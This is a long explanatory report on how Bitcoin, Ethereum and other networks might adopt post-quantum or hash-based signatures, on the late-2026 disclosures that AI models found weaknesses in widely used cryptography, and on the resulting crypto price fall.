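Moving coins to a fresh address protects them only until the owner spends from that address. If thieves could calculate private keys from public keys, Bitcoin and Ethereum would need signatures based on different mathematics. People would first have to agree on a new signature scheme. Then the operators of each network's computers would have to install software that can check the new signatures, and holders would have to move their coins to addresses that the new scheme protects.

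Bitcoin has no central authority to set a date for changing its signatures. Developers propose changes in Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), but a BIP takes effect only if the people who run the network choose software that follows it. If they disagree, the network can split, as it did in 2017 when Bitcoin Cash broke away. To lower that risk, developers prefer soft forks, which only tighten the rules, so computers running older software still accept the new blocks.

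Campbell (2025), in *Hybrid Post-Quantum Signatures for Bitcoin and Ethereum*, notes that SegWit, an earlier Bitcoin upgrade, took less than two years. But SegWit offered users improvements, whereas new signatures would raise fees immediately to guard against a danger that may never arrive. Campbell thinks it could take 10 to 15 years to persuade people to accept that, and calls the paper's own timetable of five to seven years "wildly optimistic". Google's lower estimate for a quantum attack and the AI results of 2026 came after the paper and may have softened opposition.

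Most of the delay in moving the coins would come from reaching agreement, updating wallets and getting people to act. Block space is a smaller obstacle. Lopp counts just over 16 million exposed public keys. One simple payment from each would fill about 2,200 blocks, which would take about 15 days if nobody else sent anything.

### Choosing the mathematics

Developers guarding only against quantum computers could choose any signature scheme that Shor's algorithm and related algorithms don't break. The choice is harder if AI is the threat, because a scheme that withstands known quantum attacks may still rest on mathematics in which AI could find a weakness. The attack on HAWK and the November lattice papers both exploited the structure that keeps lattice keys short.

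Hash-based signatures require much weaker assumptions. In the simplest kind, the owner picks two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a message's digest, one to stand for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the owner reveals the number that matches each bit. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published list. To sign a different message, a forger would need at least one number the owner had kept secret, and could get it only by running the hash function backwards.

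Bitcoin already depends on SHA-256 to hold its ledger together, so signatures built on it would add almost nothing new that could fail.

The signature just described is large, at 8,192 bytes (256 revealed numbers of 32 bytes each), and its key is safe for only one message. A second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers, which a forger could combine to sign a different message. Later designs group many one-time keys under one short public key. The most compact ones limit how often a key can sign or require the wallet to keep a record of which one-time keys it has used. A wallet restored from an old backup could be missing part of that record and use a key twice.

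Quantum-resistant signatures are larger than today's, which take 64 bytes. Spark's glossary entry *BIP-360 (Pay-to-Quantum-Resistant-Hash)* lists sizes from about 666 bytes for Falcon-512, a lattice scheme, to over 7,800 bytes for SPHINCS+, a hash-based scheme that NIST standardised as SLH-DSA. *Post Quantum Recovery Of Hashed Addresses With No Confiscatory Risk*, a technical post from July 2026, gives a size of around 580 bytes for an optimised hash-based signature.

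A Bitcoin block has room for 4 million units. Each byte of signature data takes one unit, and most other bytes take four. In a simple payment, which spends one earlier payment and creates two new ones, everything except the signature and the public key takes about 460 units. The last column of this table follows from those figures:

| Scheme | Mathematics | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Simple payments per block |
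|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | elliptic curve | 64 | 33 | about 7,200 |
| Optimised hash-based | hash function | about 580 | 32 (assumed) | about 3,700 |
| Falcon-512 | lattice | 666 | 897 | about 2,000 |
| ML-DSA-44 | lattice | 2,420 | 1,312 | about 950 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | hash function | 7,856 | 32 | about 480 |

Real blocks hold fewer payments than this, because many transactions spend several coins at once and need a signature for each. The ranking also depends on the length of the public key. Falcon's signature is only slightly longer than the optimised hash-based one, but its public key is so much longer that a block would hold little more than half as many payments.

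If everyone switched to SLH-DSA, Bitcoin would lose more than 90% of its capacity for simple payments, and users would bid up fees for the rest. Developers could allow larger blocks, but running a full copy of the ledger would then cost more, and fewer people would do it. Campbell reports that in tests, blockchains with a fixed group of known operators lost 52–57% of their throughput. Campbell expects open networks to lose 60–70% and their fees to be two to three times as high, but warns that results from such different systems are an unreliable guide to Bitcoin.

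SHRINCS+ is the hash-based option furthest along for Bitcoin. Jonas Nick, a researcher at the Bitcoin company Blockstream, expects a concrete proposal in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (2026).

Any signature scheme a network adopts may later be broken too. In *Crypto-Agility for Digital Assets and Blockchains*, Ivezic (2026) objects that blockchains are planning for one change when they need to be able to change schemes again and retire the old ones. Supporting several schemes at once would help only if the rules combined them properly. An address that accepts either of two signatures is only as secure as the weaker one. Requiring both would force a thief to break both schemes, but every payment would have to carry two signatures.

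### BIP-360: a new kind of address

BIP-360, *Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR)* (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024), prepares for new signatures but doesn't add any. It proposes a type of address, beginning with "bc1z", that adapts Taproot. The owner of a Taproot coin can spend it by signing with the private key that matches the public key shown on the blockchain, or by satisfying one of several scripts, short programs that set conditions such as "two of these three people must sign". BIP-360 keeps the scripts but removes the public key.

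The wallet hashes each script, then keeps hashing the results together in pairs until one 32-byte number, called the Merkle root, is left. Only the root goes on the blockchain. To spend the coin, the owner reveals one script and the few hashes that others need to recalculate the root, and the other scripts stay secret.

Older address types such as "bc1q" also hide public keys, but unlike BIP-360 addresses, they can't use the spare instructions in Taproot's script language. A later soft fork could give one of those instructions a function, such as checking a post-quantum signature.

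Until then, owners would still sign with elliptic curves. Beast and colleagues say the new addresses would protect coins from quantum computers and "future cryptanalytic approaches," but not during a payment.

The data that unlocks a coin would grow from 66 bytes, for a Taproot payment signed with the visible key, to 135. By the same arithmetic as in the table, about a tenth fewer simple payments would fit in a block. Programmers would also need to avoid creating a "bc1z" address whose tree contains only one script, because anyone could take coins from it.

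BIP-360 is still a draft. It is now in the official collection of BIPs, but Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin advances toward quantum resistance* points out that this doesn't mean it has been endorsed or will be activated.

### A backup that nobody hopes to use

Ethan Heilman, who co-wrote BIP-360, argues for putting a backup hash-based signature in one of the hidden scripts and an ordinary elliptic-curve key in another. While elliptic curves remained secure, the owner would sign with the elliptic-curve key, and the unused backup would add only a 32-byte hash to each payment. If elliptic curves were broken, the owner would reveal the hash-based script instead, and the elliptic-curve key would stay hidden.

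The backup script doesn't protect coins left at an address their owner has already paid from. A thief could work out the address's private key and spend the coins using the everyday script. To stop this, the network would have to reject elliptic-curve signatures altogether.

Heilman chose SLH-DSA as the backup, although it takes up the most space of any scheme in the table. It would be expensive to use, but an owner would need it only once, to move coins to whatever scheme replaced elliptic curves. That would give other schemes longer to mature before Bitcoin had to choose one. Waiting looks sensible because AI has weakened lattice schemes since July.

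Haseeb Qureshi's "cryptographic recovery mode" extends this idea to a whole network, which would prepare a hash-based backup signature in advance and switch to it if the usual signatures failed. Account holders would have to register their backup keys before ECDSA was broken, because afterwards a thief could sign a registration as well.

The network would also need a way to decide when to switch to the backup. A false alarm would force everyone into slow and expensive payments, but waiting for certainty could allow the first thefts to happen before the switch. Qureshi's idea is still a proposal, and its cost would depend on how often people had to use the backup.

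The July post describes a precaution that wouldn't require owners to move their coins. An owner uses the existing private key to sign a statement naming a new quantum-safe key, then has the statement timestamped. If elliptic-curve cryptography were later broken, the network could agree to accept statements timestamped before a deadline.

That works against quantum computers if everyone can agree on a date before a capable machine exists. It is weaker against a mathematical break, because nobody would know which dates were safe. A thief who had secretly found a method could timestamp claims to exposed coins well before the deadline, and those claims would look as valid as the owners'.

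### BIP-361: a timetable for the old signatures

Adding new signatures would still leave a problem if millions of coins stayed under the old ones. BIP-361 is a plan to retire ECDSA and Schnorr signatures. Its first version, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025), warned that holders who failed to upgrade would "certainly lose access" to their funds. The current draft, *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), warns only of "additional friction".

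The timetable starts when the network activates BIP-361, which requires a post-quantum signature scheme first. About three years later, in Phase A, the network would stop accepting payments to old-style addresses, though people could still spend from them. Two years after that, in Phase B, an owner spending a coin with an old signature would also have to pass a test that a thief with the private key could not.

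Such a test is possible because most wallets built since 2012 derive their private keys from a single seed. At certain steps, the wallet produces a new private key by hashing an earlier one. Someone who breaks the elliptic curve can work out the new private key from its public key, but would have to reverse the hash function to find the earlier one. The owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know the earlier key without revealing it. Lopp and colleagues call this a rescue protocol. It would also work after a mathematical break, as long as the hash function remained secure.

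Live Bitcoin News' *Your Bitcoin could be frozen, BIP 361 just made that conversation official* reports that a reviewer called Conduition criticised an earlier draft for omitting this option. Including it makes the plan much less harsh, but the rescue isn't ready. Lopp and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how many old coins it could cover.

They know of no way to rescue coins in Bitcoin's oldest format, which include most of those thought to be Satoshi's. No known method can distinguish the owner of such a coin from someone who has calculated its private key. For these coins they support a separate proposal called Hourglass, which would limit how quickly anyone could spend them. If the limit were one bitcoin per block, for example, spending the roughly 1.7 million coins in this format would take more than 30 years. But elsewhere in the draft they warn that slowing thefts leads to bidding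 wars, in which miners collect much of the stolen money as fees.

The schedule is also long. If the SHRINCS+ proposal arrives in 2027 and the network takes two years to activate it together with BIP-361, about as long as SegWit took, Phase A would begin in 2032 and Phase B in 2034. Several published forecasts put Q-day before that, and Drake's period of greatest AI risk is 2027 to 2028. In an emergency the network could skip the waiting periods, but only if developers had already written and tested the rescue software. Otherwise it would have to either let thieves spend the old coins or block everyone from spending them.

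### Should the network freeze old coins?

Some owners would fail even a well-designed test, and others would never hear about it. People were already arguing over what to do with these owners' coins before the AI scare. In *A quantum threat to Bitcoin has some asking the unthinkable* (Roberts, 2026), published in April, the Bitcoin historian Pete Rizzo compares the question to interpreting someone's will. He thinks destroying another person's coins goes against Bitcoin's values, and says the people who want a compulsory upgrade are mostly market players protecting a valuation that assumes Satoshi's coins are gone forever.

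The property-rights case doesn't depend on Satoshi being alive. An owner might be in prison, or might have left the keys in a safe that the heirs haven't opened yet. Bitcoin is meant to let whoever holds the private key spend the coins without anyone's permission. If the network made one exception, even for a good reason, holders would have to wonder what might justify another.

JP Richardson, who runs the wallet company Exodus, also opposes forcing people to upgrade. He expects the theft of Satoshi's coins to be "brutal…but not the end of Bitcoin", and thinks users will adopt new signatures voluntarily. Both men doubt that a compulsory plan could ever win enough support among developers.

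Supporters of restrictions reply that leaving the coins alone wouldn't preserve anyone's property either, because the first person with a working method would take them. Lopp and colleagues cite Satoshi's remark that lost coins are a "donation to everyone", because they make the rest worth slightly more. They argue that, by the same logic, stolen coins that return to circulation are a theft from everyone.

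Lopp's essay on quantum attacks describes worse damage than a fall in price. A hostile government with two million stolen bitcoins could fill blocks with its own transactions for about 40 years, at a fee of 100 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per byte of block space. Other people could never be sure what fee would get a payment through. The government could also offer miners very large fees to rewrite recent blocks. Lopp calculates that 10 bitcoins might be enough to tempt a miner with 30% of the network's computing power, though the calculation leaves out the miner's reputation and other risks. These attacks would continue after an ordinary thief would have sold the coins.

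Lopp also told critics that nobody can be forced to move coins or to accept coins protected by a broken signature scheme. This fairly describes how Bitcoin works, but it doesn't settle who would be wronged. A rescue protocol would reduce the dispute by letting many owners keep their coins. But for the oldest coins, any rule that stops a thief would also stop a living owner who didn't move them in time.

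Drake expects the market to decide. In an interview, *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), he described a split into two versions of Bitcoin, one that destroys the old coins and one that leaves them alone. Every holder would start with coins on both versions and could sell whichever they liked less. Drake said that Michael Saylor, the founder of Strategy, favoured destroying the old coins and might hold enough bitcoin to decide the result. Large holders would lose the most if thieves sold many stolen coins, so letting the market decide would favour their interests, however strong the property-rights case is.

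### Ethereum, Solana and Zcash

Ethereum has a plan with a target date of 2029. It has more to replace than Bitcoin because the operators who confirm its blocks also sign with elliptic curves. But the Ethereum Foundation has a team working on the problem, and the network's users are more used to major rule changes.

One part of the plan is account abstraction, which lets each account set its own rule for authorising payments. A user could then change signature schemes without waiting for everyone else. Buterin (2024) argued in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* that Ethereum was already well placed to carry out a recovery fork in a sudden emergency. Users would have to download new wallet software, but few would lose their money.

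In *Bitcoin plummets as experts warn 'window is closing' to adopt post-quantum standards*, Combs (2026) reports that Jack Hidary of the security company SandboxAQ said Ethereum was prepared and Bitcoin needed to move faster. "Prepared" is generous, because Ethereum's upgrade still has about three years to go. SandboxAQ also sells post-quantum security, so it benefits when customers hurry.

Solana, a network known for fast and cheap payments, has an earlier target. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning, and Who Is Upgrading* (Stone, 2026) reports that developers at Anza, which writes software for Solana, aim to offer protection on the live network by 31 March 2027. Users could keep their address, register a backup key, and switch to it if today's signatures broke. This resembles Qureshi's recovery mode and spares people the risks of moving their funds. It would still leave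 out anyone who didn't register in time, and the votes by which Solana's operators agree on blocks would get a separate upgrade later.

The Zakura team has proposed Bonsai, a hash-based signature for the public addresses of Zcash, a currency designed for privacy. Stone reports that Zakura wanted to release it "within weeks", but on 4 December Zcash's index of formal proposals did not yet list it. Bonsai would not fix a weakness in Zcash's private payments, which rely on proofs that use elliptic curves. Drake warned in the interview that someone who broke them could create unlimited new coins without anyone noticing.

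### The warning that Bitcoin would die

Bitcoin has no date for adopting new signatures. In early December, Christian Papathanasiou, a co-author of BIP-361, warned that Bitcoin would "effectively die" without an upgrade. The Russian outlet RBC relayed the warning from the Financial Times in *Криптокомпании увидели опасность скорой «смерти биткоина»* (2026). In *比特币的“生死时刻” 行业高管呼吁*, the Chinese journalist 周 (2026) also quotes him as saying that people can no longer "hope and pray" that someone will act.

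Papathanasiou was promoting his own proposal, and the warning applies only if somebody can break the signatures. In that case, "die" is a reasonable word for what could happen to Bitcoin as money.

Saylor answered that Bitcoin can upgrade, that developers are already preparing, and that there is no public evidence that an AI or quantum attack has broken its cryptography. 周 reports that Strategy, Coinbase and the fund manager BlackRock helped set up an alliance earlier in 2026 to fund research into Bitcoin's security. The money can speed up the design and testing of a signature scheme, but thousands of independent operators would still have to agree to use it.

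Adam Back, the chief executive of Blockstream, questioned whether signatures are as urgent as encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026). A spy can record an encrypted message now and read it years later, so encryption has to improve long before an attack becomes possible. A signature only has to be secure when the network checks it. Bitcoin's developers therefore have until just before an attack becomes possible to finish upgrading its signatures, but nobody knows when that will be.

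## What the US government and the AI companies disclosed in December

On Wednesday 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the findings were theirs. Neither the government nor the companies named an algorithm, so the public still doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect Bitcoin.

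### Two documents on one day

The NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement for industry and the general public. Much of it praises American leadership in "Super Intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI. In two sentences about the news itself, the agencies wrote that American companies had recently disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", and that, after consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly, and cited a June executive order meant to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography.

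The NSA published its own notice the same day for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes these systems as the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. The NSA told them to "immediately accelerate" the move. It wrote that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and that some equipment checks signatures with hardware that can't be updated after purchase.

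Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). A close reading shows that they are compatible. The NSA applied "significant threat" to the discoveries and quantum computing together, and didn't say how much of the threat came from AI. The joint statement denies only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Both texts are consistent with an attack that only a rich government could afford, or one that needed several more years of work. People who run military networks have to plan for both cases, because their enemies have large budgets and they may have to keep secrets for decades.

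Bitcoin falls somewhere between the two audiences. If the weaknesses did affect its signatures, an attack too expensive to use against someone's bank login might still be profitable against an exchange with thousands of bitcoins at one exposed address. But Bitcoin has no secret messages to record, so one of the NSA's main reasons for hurrying doesn't apply.

Some of the urgency also had nothing to do with AI. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA was writing a month before a standing deadline of 1 January for national security systems. Even so, Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called the warning "quite rare", as Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's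 call the same day.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the centre, so his assessment is not fully independent confirmation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in recent months, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. Fixing a flaw in the mathematics may mean replacing the algorithm, rather than just correcting a program with an update.

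The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November. This is useful news for Bitcoin whatever the weaknesses turn out to be, because two possible replacements for its signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are NIST standards. The doubts that the lattice papers raised about ML-DSA remain.

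Anthropic and OpenAI also said the findings were not "an immediate threat to the public". Outsiders can't check that, but both companies have moved up their deadlines for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had planned to take several more years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Google's deadline is 2029, and Bitcoin has no target date. Ethereum's developers had been aiming for 2029, but on 1 December EconoTimes gave mid-2028 as the target for the network's post-quantum and AI-resistant upgrades.

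The people who know most about the weaknesses evidently think that fixing them quickly is worth the expense. But their deadline isn't a forecast of when an attack will work. The companies have years of confidential traffic to protect, and they can replace software on their own computers without needing thousands of other people to agree.

The AI companies will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

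The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". If they expect others to make similar discoveries, they can't expect secrecy to protect anyone for long. They didn't say whether both had found the same weakness. A shared discovery would support the argument, made during November's rumours, that rival models tend to reach the same results at about the same time.

### What remains undisclosed

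Torpey (2026) reported in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* that, as of 6 December, the companies still had not said which algorithms the findings affect. Nobody with access to the findings has publicly confirmed or ruled out a weakness in ECDSA or secp256k1.

No one has said how much easier the discoveries make an attack, either. The word "weaknesses" is broad enough to cover both of Anthropic's July results: the practical attack on the smallest version of HAWK and the attack on shortened AES that nobody could carry out.

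In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it are staying quiet. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and thinks that NIST, which sets civilian standards, and not the NSA, should speak for the government.

Naming the algorithm would show rival labs, and thieves with access to a good model, where to look. But keeping it secret also makes it impossible to reassure people who have nothing to fear. Bitcoin's price fell steeply that week, although nobody had said that the discoveries affected Bitcoin.

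### Two readings of the NSA's advice

Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered the bounty for the origin of the NIST curves, published an interpretation within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, based it on a technical document that the NSA released with its notice. In that document, the NSA told operators to list the algorithms their systems use and check for any that it hasn't approved. Its examples include:

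- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, whose names give their size in bits,
- EdDSA, another signature scheme that uses elliptic curves,
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses elliptic curves with an extra operation.

RSA is not among the examples. The NSA recommended P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the keys at the root of a system's chain of trust, and it allowed 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems.

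Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. He named P-256 and Curve25519, two curves that protect much of the web's traffic. He thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned no such advance. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, but it now accepted one that combined Curve25519 with the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, which was another sign of hurry.

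He did not mention secp256k1, but the NSA's wording covers it, along with every other curve except P-384 and P-521. The wording also covers BLS, the pairing-based signatures that Ethereum's operators use to confirm blocks. But being on such a broad list is weak evidence that any one item is insecure. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so it may leave out secure ones.

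Ryan Hurst says he trusts Valsorda's judgment, but he is less confident about what the list implies. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see them in the new document "with or without a new attack".

This weakens what looks like Valsorda's best evidence, which is that the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA keys but flags a 256-bit elliptic curve that is supposed to be equally strong. The difference suggests that the agency knows something bad about the curve, but it had the same preference before these discoveries. Its tolerance of 2,048-bit RSA, which is supposed to be weaker than either, fits Valsorda's reading better, though it may only reflect what old equipment can run.

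Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the NSA has not confirmed Valsorda's reading and that the agency does not say in its document that anyone has broken an algorithm. Valsorda had inferred that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were unaffected, and the companies said the same three days later. This was his safest inference, because the NSA was telling people to move to those standards.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't give all the details yet, and urged people to move to post-quantum standards, which he thought might be better called "post-AI". Drake had used almost the same term in October.

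In Constantin's headline, Prince tells people to assume that anything using RSA is affected, which seems to contradict Valsorda. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) removes the contradiction by quoting Prince more fully: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." That description covers Bitcoin's signatures and nearly all the public-key cryptography that organisations are trying to replace. The quotation may not reveal much about what Prince learned in the briefing, because someone who wanted people to upgrade but couldn't say which algorithm was weak would have good reason to name both families.

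### How the October argument looked afterwards

The companies attribute the December findings only to unreleased models. The findings are not in OpenAI's October papers, and nobody has said that the model behind those papers was one of the unreleased models.

Still, the three agencies wrote that AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and that this ability had "real implications" for cryptographic systems, the same connection that had worried people in October. In October, it was mostly a prediction that AI models would go from proving theorems to weakening cryptography in use, but by December two companies had said that their models had done so.

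Scott Aaronson had noticed that OpenAI's October release contained no cryptography, and the disclosures also make that absence look more suspicious. Both companies now say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so it is less plausible that nobody had given the model such problems. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was already holding back a result on 6 October or found its weakness later, because the dates haven't been disclosed.

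Eight weeks before the NSA's notice, Drake had told people to brace for a break of ECDSA. His general expectation, that AI could undermine cryptography in use before quantum computers did, looks much more plausible than it did in October. No one has confirmed his specific fear that someone could recover a private key within about a week on available hardware. The December findings would bear it out only if they concerned elliptic curves, extended to secp256k1 and led to an affordable attack.

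If someone gave each of those conditions an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold would be one in eight, or 12.5%. These odds are only illustrative, and no public evidence supports them. But with odds like these, a person could think that Bitcoin is probably unaffected and still see more danger than the 5% that Haseeb Qureshi left for everything that might go wrong.

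Drake seems to have become more certain. On 2 December, according to EconoTimes, he described a proposed Ethereum upgrade that would replace ECDSA, BLS and another algebraic component, KZG. A day later, according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), he urged custodians to adopt bunker mode and Binance to migrate its exposed cold storage (coins whose private keys it keeps offline). He also claimed that AI had found an attack on standard elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The article is AI-generated and calls the attack unconfirmed, so it adds little evidence that such an attack exists.

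In October, Yehuda Lindell said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a weakening in the mathematics of elliptic curves, and that is still true of the published research. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

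But a lack of published evidence is less reassuring now that two companies have admitted to keeping weaknesses secret. They may already have known about those weaknesses when Lindell spoke. His description of the warning as "the very definition of FUD" is also harder to defend now that the NSA has told operators of classified systems to hurry, partly because of discoveries by AI companies.

Lindell also argued that skill at proving theorems doesn't show an ability to solve the particular problem behind ECDSA, and that argument has held up better. The models have weakened some cryptography in use, but the public can't tell whether that includes elliptic curves. If the companies eventually name only RSA, Lindell will have been right about the curves, although people would trust them less after seeing another old and heavily studied system broken. He will have been wrong about the mathematics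 if the companies name 256-bit curves, even if he described the evidence he had fairly.

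## How crypto prices moved from October to December

Bitcoin lost almost half its value in the two months after OpenAI's release, falling from about $86,300 on the morning of 6 October to about $46,500 on 7 December. Two-thirds of that fall came before the US government's announcement of 2 December, so its warning about AI and cryptography can't fully explain the fall.

### The price record

The table's prices up to 2 December come from *Fortune*'s regular morning note on Bitcoin's price. For example, *Current price of Bitcoin for October 7, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives $83,759 at 7:15 a.m. US Eastern time. The prices for 3 December come from two secondary sources. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) is an article made with AI tools that relays data from CNBC and other outlets, and Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum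 Warning* (2026) is a newsletter that relays figures from the crypto news site CoinDesk. The last price is from Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Bitcoin | Ether | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $86,281 | not found | Hostetler |
| 7 October | $83,759 | $2,579 | Hostetler |
| 8 October | $82,622 | $2,550 | Hostetler |
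| 9 and 16 October | not found | not found | |
| 23 October | $81,546 | not found | Hostetler |
| 26–30 October | not found | not found | |
| 2 November | $78,034 | not found | Hostetler |
| 6 November | $76,024 | not found | Hostetler |
| 20 November | $61,322 | not found | Hostetler |
| 1 December | $61,216 | not found | Hostetler |
| 2 December | $59,818 | about $1,640 | Hostetler; Ether calculated |
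| 3 December | $50,926 (low) | about $1,540 | Inquisitr; Crypto With Block |
| 4–6 December | not found | not found | |
| 7 December | about $46,500 | not found | Tangermann |

The Ether price for 2 December is based on CoinDesk's report the next morning that Ether had fallen about 6%, to near $1,540. Small differences between figures mean little. Hostetler's note of 6 November, for example, gives a price for 6 October about $390 lower than the table's, probably because it was taken at a different time of day.

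### Was October "barely a ripple"?

On 12 October Roberts wrote that the news of OpenAI's results had caused "barely a ripple in the market". He found this encouraging because it suggested that crypto and financial leaders had at least some time to decide what to do.

Bitcoin fell 2.92% between the mornings of 6 and 7 October, the day of the release. Hostetler's earlier notes give daily changes of +2.09% (7 July), −1.81% (8 July), −1.14% (14 August) and −0.46% (31 August). The average size of those four changes is about 1.4%, so the fall after the release was about twice the usual daily change. If daily changes followed a bell curve with that average size, bitcoin would move at least 2.9% in either direction about one day in eleven.

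Four days are a small sample and probably make Bitcoin look less volatile than it was. Its price rose by 25% between 14 and 31 August, equivalent to a gain of 1.3% every day. Some days in between almost certainly had much larger moves. Later in the autumn, the same series includes one-day falls of 5.23% and 3.80%.

The next day's fall, from 7 to 8 October, was 1.35%, almost exactly the average. Ether fell 1.1%. Most of the first reaction to Justin Drake's warning that ECDSA might fail within months came during that day.

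Roberts' description was fair, although the fall of $2,522 per coin took about $50 billion off the value of the roughly 20 million bitcoins in existence. The fall doesn't seem to have continued an earlier slide, since dpa-AFX's *Mixed Mood In Crypto Markets* (2026) reported that the total value of cryptocurrencies was slightly up on the morning of 6 October.

Investors may have needed more than two days to understand the papers, but prices showed little sign of a delayed reaction in the next two weeks. On 23 October, Bitcoin was only 1.3% lower than on 8 October. By 2 November, it was 9.6% below its price on the morning of the release. Some of that fall may have been a slow response to AI, but thieves also stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October, and US authorities have linked the theft to North Korea.

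Roberts' inference about how long the networks had to prepare is weaker than his description of the market. A calm price shows that traders weren't very worried, but few of them could judge whether someone was close to breaking an elliptic curve, so it is weak evidence of how much time was left.

### The fall of 3 December

Bitcoin traded above $59,000 on 2 December, when the US agencies issued their warning. The next day the price fell to about $51,000, then recovered to more than $54,000 by late morning in New York, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Inquisitr gives the low as $50,926, the lowest price since August 2024.

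Reports that day put the fall at between 9% and 14% because they measured it at different times. Crypto With Block reported a fall of 8.9% over 24 hours, with the price at $54,400. CoinDesk reported at around 5 a.m. that the price had fallen more than 10%, to below $53,000. The low was 14.9% below Wednesday morning's price of $59,818.

Shares in companies that depend on Bitcoin fell too. Before the US stock market opened, Coinbase was down around 12% and Strategy nearly 20%. By then, Strategy's coins were worth less than the company had paid for them.

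Crypto companies tried to calm their customers. Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng wrote, "Let's be clear: your crypto is safe". Nobody had shown an attack on Bitcoin, but Teng couldn't say what was in findings that the government and the AI companies were keeping secret. The other co-chief executive, Yi He, said that quantum computers were still far from breaking the networks' signatures. That was true, but people feared that AI had found a method that worked on ordinary computers. Jeff Lunglhofer, Coinbase's chief security officer, more cautiously said there was no reason to panic but called upgrading cryptography "more urgent today than it was a week ago".

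On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Tangermann judged that this had done little to stop the losses. Bitcoin was at about $46,500 on Monday, down 20% on the week and at a level last seen in early 2024. These prices are too far apart in time to show whether the statement briefly raised the price over the weekend.

### Why the loss figures differ

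The reports of 3 December also differed on total forced liquidations. CoinDesk reported more than $1.4 billion, while Inquisitr reported more than $2.2 billion in the 24 hours to 7:59 a.m. Both figures came from the data company CoinGlass, but Inquisitr's was taken later, after more trades had been closed.

Suppose Dan puts up $6,000 and borrows $54,000 to buy one bitcoin at $60,000. If the price falls to $54,000, he has lost all his own money, so the exchange will sell the coin shortly before that point to protect the loan. If he had put up $9,000, he could have held on until the price approached $51,000. As Bitcoin fell through the morning, more cautious traders were therefore forced to sell too, and each forced sale could push the price lower and trigger others. Most real trades of this kind use futures contracts instead of loans, but the arithmetic is similar.

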